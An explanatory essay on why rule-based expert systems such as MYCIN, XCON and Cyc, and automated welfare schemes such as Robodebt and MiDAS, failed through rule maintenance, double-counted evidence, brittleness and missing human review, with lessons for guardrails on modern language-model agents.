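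| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable, out of 80 | Cases where most evaluators accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
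| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN led the highest-rated specialist by two ratings out of 80, on only ten cases, so the trial shows that it was about as good as the specialists, not that it was better. All the scores are low because the evaluators disagreed with each other. In the three cases where MYCIN did not win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and many evaluators wanted two drugs. MYCIN also prescribed antibiotics sparingly. The hospital's doctors had prescribed two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

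All ten patients had meningitis, which MYCIN had rules for. The trial therefore tested MYCIN's competence within its field, but not how it would handle a patient with a condition outside it.

MYCIN was never used on the wards. Its developers had planned to test it there, but retired its knowledge base on infectious diseases in 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's book, gives reasons that had little to do with the quality of the program's advice. A consultation took 50 or 60 typed answers, and the number grew with the knowledge base. Physicians could not enter the fact they thought most important until the program prompted for it. They also had to type in laboratory results that were already stored on other computers in the same building. MYCIN ran only on expensive research machines, and no funding agency would support both the medical work and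 the AI research. The chapter calls it naive, in retrospect, to have expected that a demonstrated need and a high-performing program would be enough.

### XCON and the changing catalogue

XCON did get into daily use. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers assemble computers from a long list of components, but many orders left out an essential part or combined incompatible parts. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a rule-based program, first called R1, to correct the orders. According to McDermott's *The Formative Years*, the program made each order complete and consistent, then drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. DEC's manufacturing organisation used it regularly from January 1980. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reports that it came to configure almost every computer system DEC sold and saved the company $25 million a year.

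DEC had at first assumed that it could take the program from the university and keep it running. Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside the company, says that the system arrived with about 750 rules and needed correcting and extending before anyone could depend on it. DEC gave the job to a group of mostly engineers with no expertise in AI. Nobody in the group knew the language the rules were written in, and they needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before they could manage alone. By then the system had about 1,000 rules. It had 2,500 when Polit wrote, and 6,200 by the time of Soloway, Bachant and Jensen's *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987).

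About half of those rules changed every year. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) cites a similar estimate by DEC, that 40% to 50% of the product knowledge changed annually. If half of 6,200 rules change in a year, the maintainers have to make about 60 changes correctly every week. They also could not choose when to make them, because a configurator that lacks information about a new product can't produce a valid order for it.

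Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC trained maintenance staff through a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. It also divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise in part of the catalogue, since the whole had become too complicated for one person. It developed a new rule language, RIME, to make the rules easier to change.

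AT&T had a similar problem with telephone equipment, where some products changed almost as fast as DEC's. Wright and colleagues describe the configurator it built, PROSE, which keeps facts about the products separate from the procedures that use those facts. For example, one kind of shelf has seven slots shared by two types of circuit pack, so it can hold at most seven packs in total. PROSE uses this one constraint both to generate configurations and to check customers' own. If somebody asks for four packs of each type, the program reports a contradiction. Its language can also catch many contradictions between product descriptions, much as a compiler catches a number used where text is required.

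These checks made upkeep easier, and explicit rules still have this advantage. But the checks compare the knowledge base only with itself. If AT&T's engineers had redesigned the shelf with eight slots and told nobody, the old statement would still have been consistent with everything else in PROSE.

### Knowledge that experts could not state

*Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter of the MYCIN book, uses the term knowledge acquisition for transferring expertise from a person, a textbook or another source to a program in usable form. By the 1980s, researchers regarded this as the main bottleneck in building expert systems.

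Experts can solve a case without being able to list the rules they follow. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that experts found it much easier to criticise the program's answer for a particular patient than to review the rules in the abstract. The first version of a rule was often too general, and the way to discover this was to run cases. Such a rule therefore stays too general until a case exposes the problem, which may happen after the system is in use.

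The group found few shortcuts. A program that read journal articles would have needed people to simplify the articles first, which was as much work as writing the rules. Tools that let physicians edit the rules themselves worked for simple subjects, but physicians had too little time to use them for complicated ones. When experts used different concepts, no tool could reconcile them, so the group put one person in charge of keeping the knowledge base coherent.

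They also counted how often each rule fired. A rule that never fired on the test cases might cover a rare disease, in which case it should stay as it was, or it might have a mistake in its conditions that kept it from firing. The count was zero in both cases, so a person had to check the rule.

### Why weighted rules can't be changed one at a time

The MYCIN group hoped that people could add, remove or edit each rule without thinking about the others. David Heckerman and Eric Horvitz called this a myth in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (1986). In ordinary logic, "if A then B" stays true whatever else one adds. But a rule that only partly supports its conclusion has a weight, and the right weight depends on the other rules in the system.

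MYCIN's weights, called certainty factors, ran up to 1 for evidence in favour of a conclusion. If two rules supported the same conclusion with weights x and y, their combined weight was

x + y(1 − x).

MYCIN ignored conclusions whose weight did not exceed 0.2. At one point, two of its rules each gave 0.1 for *Streptococcus*. Together they came to 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19, so MYCIN did not consider the organism on their evidence alone. If somebody added a third rule with a weight of 0.1 and all three fired, the total would be 0.19 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.271, and *Streptococcus* would join the list of possible causes. The person adding the rule might think of it as a minor addition, but its effect would depend on two rules that they may never have read.

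The trouble is worse when two rules rely on the same evidence. Suppose the disk agent may delete a paper once its certainty that a tape copy exists reaches 0.95. One rule gives 0.8 if the backup log records the copy. A colleague later adds another that gives 0.8 if the nightly report lists it. Each weight is reasonable by itself, but when both rules fire, the agent counts the same evidence twice, reaches 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.96, and deletes the original.

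But the backup software writes the nightly report from the log, so the report adds no evidence and the certainty should have stayed at 0.8. MYCIN's designers treated a weight as roughly the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If the probability of a copy was 50% beforehand, a certainty of 0.8 raises it to 90% and 0.96 raises it to 98%. The agent therefore acts as if the chance of destroying the only copy were 1 in 50, when it is 1 in 10.

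No choice of weights repairs this, as the table shows.

| Weights of the log rule and the report rule | Only the log is available | Only the report is available | Both are available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct result | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The colleague has to replace both rules with one rule that gives 0.8 if the log *or* the report mentions the copy. To do that, they have to know that the first rule exists and where the nightly report comes from.

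New information can also weaken an old inference. Suppose a missing log entry suggests that copying failed, but the log server turns out to have been down. The missing entry is then very weak evidence of failure. The exception belongs in the original rule, which somebody again has to find and edit. Adding a separate rule that a broken server suggests successful copying would be wrong, because a broken server is no evidence about the tape.

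MYCIN's designers knew about the first problem. They wanted overlapping evidence, so that one missing test result would not ruin a consultation, but *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that this conflicts with the way the weights combine. They recommended putting related evidence into one rule where possible and otherwise choosing compromise weights, like those in the last row of the table. This worked fairly well in practice. Small errors in a weight, such as 0.7 instead of 0.8, made little difference to MYCIN's advice, which the trial showed to be good. However, the method relied on only a few rules applying to any one conclusion, because with many rules, weak evidence would push every hypothesis towards 0.99.

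A Bayesian network avoids the double counting because it records which facts depend on which. But someone still has to know that the report comes from the log before they can add that connection.

### Cyc and the edge of competence

John McCarthy once told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid came from a male patient, and MYCIN accepted it. It had a rule that men are not pregnant, but evidently no rule that excluded amniotic fluid from a man. McCarthy gave a more serious example in a 1984 essay. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would prescribe only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of the diarrhoea long before then. Nobody had written a rule about treating the diarrhoea because a physician would know to do it.

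Researchers called this brittleness. A brittle system works well within its field but fails suddenly outside it, and gives no warning that it has left the field. MYCIN chose from a fixed list of 120 organisms, so it could not identify a cause that was not on the list, however well that cause fitted the patient's case.

Douglas Lenat thought expert systems needed common sense. In 1984, after EURISKO, he started Cyc, a project to write down the everyday knowledge people take for granted, such as that a person can't be in two places at once. An expert system facing an unfamiliar case could then fall back on this general knowledge. Lenat also expected that Cyc would eventually have enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading and running its own experiments.

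Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions, which took some $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. It found some commercial and government uses, such as turning medical researchers' questions into database queries at the Cleveland Clinic. But it never became able to learn by itself on the scale Lenat had hoped for, and the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos has called it a failure for that reason. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who are much more sympathetic to symbolic methods, pointed out in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could and could not do. Without one, it is hard to say how much of the brittleness Cyc removed.

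In 2023, shortly before Lenat's death, he and Marcus argued that language models and a system like Cyc could make up for each other's weaknesses. By then, language models had acquired most of the everyday knowledge Lenat wanted Cyc to have, from text that people had written for other purposes. They don't store this knowledge as assertions that people can look up and correct, and they can fail to apply it. Still, a current model would recognize that a male patient can't have amniotic fluid, even though nobody wrote a rule about it.

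### Robodebt: an average treated as proof

Expert systems usually advised someone who could ignore the advice. Government agencies have since used much simpler rules to make decisions about hundreds of thousands of people, often without anyone reviewing the individual case.

The amount of many Australian welfare payments depends on what a person earned each fortnight, which recipients report themselves. The tax office records what employers paid them over the year. Between 2015 and 2019, a government scheme known as Robodebt compared the two records. If they disagreed and the recipient did not supply payslips or other evidence, the scheme spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights and claimed back any benefits that this average seemed to rule out.

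Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses their job, and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefits, correctly reporting no income. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, their income is A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (the real formulas are more complicated), an income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450. The scheme therefore claims 13 × A$450 = A$5,850 from a person who owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with the same income all year, but many people on benefits have irregular work, and their records were the most likely to disagree.

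When it approved a settlement in 2021, the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to repay the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay a further A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. These figures show how many people the government pursued without lawful proof, but not how many of the amounts were wrong, because the government cancelled the debts instead of recalculating them.

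The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its rule wrongly treated an average as evidence of what somebody earned in a particular fortnight, when the law required the actual earnings. Government lawyers had warned about this in 2014, before the scheme began. The software did what its specification required, so testing against that specification would not have revealed the problem.

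Removing human review was a separate decision. Before Robodebt, officers investigated mismatches, for instance by asking the employer for payroll records, and treated an average as at most a reason to look further. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the records themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier, and the average became the default. Officers would have caught many of the false debts, but they could have investigated only a small fraction of the cases the scheme processed. Automation with the right rule would also have been much less harmful, because a program that used actual fortnightly pay could have worked out most debts correctly without any officers.

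### MiDAS: silence treated as fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The system averaged a person's income over the weeks of a quarter, so someone who worked for part of the quarter and then claimed benefits could appear to have hidden earnings while unemployed.

Unlike Robodebt, MiDAS also decided whether the person had lied. It sent a multiple-choice questionnaire and allowed ten days for a reply. For many people, the questionnaire went to an online account they had no reason to check, because they had stopped claiming benefits. If they did not answer, or chose certain answers, the system found them guilty of fraud. The penalty was four times the benefits in question, so a person told to repay $2,000 owed another $8,000, plus interest.

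The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015, when it stopped letting the system decide alone.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

That comes to about 44,000 false findings of fraud. The agency refunded about $21 million.

The second row gives a rough idea of how much human review can achieve. The cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not be what halved the error rate. But even with human involvement, the agency got 44% of its fraud findings wrong, which is far too high for such a serious accusation. An employee who sees an averaged income and an unanswered questionnaire and takes both at face value will reach the same conclusion as the program. Review helps only if the reviewer has information that the rule lacks,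 such as payslips or a conversation with the person, and has time to use it.

The rule had two faults. Averaging produced false discrepancies, as in Australia, and treating silence as an admission turned those discrepancies into findings about someone's intentions. Better income data would have fixed only the first fault, since a person with a real discrepancy may have made an honest mistake.

### How far the evidence reaches

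These cases have serious limits as evidence about the alignment of goal-seeking agents. MYCIN only gave advice. XCON came closer to seeking a goal, because it built a configuration to meet a customer's order, but it could not act on anything outside the order. Robodebt and MiDAS had no planner and considered no alternatives; they applied a formula, and officials decided what consequences the results would have. No rule in any of these systems led the program to acquire resources or resist correction.

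Many expert systems also failed in ways that hurt only their owners. If a system costs more to maintain than it saves, the company stops using it, which provides some protection against its errors. A system is dangerous when it is wrong but cheap to run. Robodebt brought in money, at least at first, so the people funding it had no financial reason to look for its errors.

Failures also get more attention than successes, so the well-known cases show how rules can go wrong but not how often. Payroll programs and tax calculators apply thousands of explicit rules every day, and no public inquiry is set up when they work.

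The record does show that being able to read a rule is not enough to keep it right. Dividing an annual income by 26 is about as transparent as a rule can be, and lawyers had seen what was wrong with it before the scheme started. The error survived because the people who understood it had no power to stop the scheme, and the people with that power did not use it. Transparency did help afterwards, because a court could establish exactly what the rule did and that it did the same to everyone. That would have been much harder if a neural network had estimated each person's debt.

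### Old failures in new agents

Hybrid agents avoid several of the problems that expert systems had. A language model can read the patient's notes, so nobody has to type 60 answers. It can also draft rules from a policy document in minutes, though models that write planning domains still tend to leave out preconditions. When a case is unfamiliar, the agent can fall back on the model's broad knowledge, which Cyc was meant to provide.

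This knowledge protects people only if the model is in a position to use it. If a language model had only written Robodebt's letters, they would have been clearer and more polite, but the debts would still have been false. If it had instead checked each case before a letter went out, with access to payslips and permission to stop the claim, it could have found that the person had lost their job in the middle of the year. Similarly, a model in an airline agent with a symbolic guardrail may be able to identify a wrong rule, but it can't override the rule, and in general it shouldn't be able to.

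Guardrails have almost the same maintenance problem as expert systems. An airline that changes its refund policy has to change the guardrail on the same day, just as DEC had to update XCON for each new product. A language model can't supply the new policy from its training, because the policy did not exist then. Passengers complain if the old guardrail is too strict, and somebody fixes it, but if it is too lax, the agent goes on granting refunds that the airline no longer allows, and nobody outside the airline has a reason to report it. Besides a named owner, each rule therefore needs a review date and a note of the policy sentence it comes from.

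A guardrail that has blocked nothing for six months is ambiguous in the same way as a MYCIN rule that never fired. The agent may never have tried the forbidden action, or the rule may check a field that a software update has renamed. Developers can find out whether the guardrail works by attempting the forbidden action in a test copy of the system, and they should repeat this test whenever the tools change.

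Double counting is also a problem in agents that have no certainty factors. Three language models that all read the same faulty backup log should count as one source. Double counting was easier to detect in the old rule base, because someone could trace both of its rules back to the log. With several models, a developer has to record which sources each one used.

People also need a way to bring a wrong automated decision to someone who can change it. For the people in Michigan, that process began with an account they no longer checked. A hybrid agent could make it much easier to object, because it can hold a conversation and understand an explanation that doesn't fit a form. But if the person doesn't reply, the agent has no new information about what they did, and its rules should not let it treat their silence as evidence.
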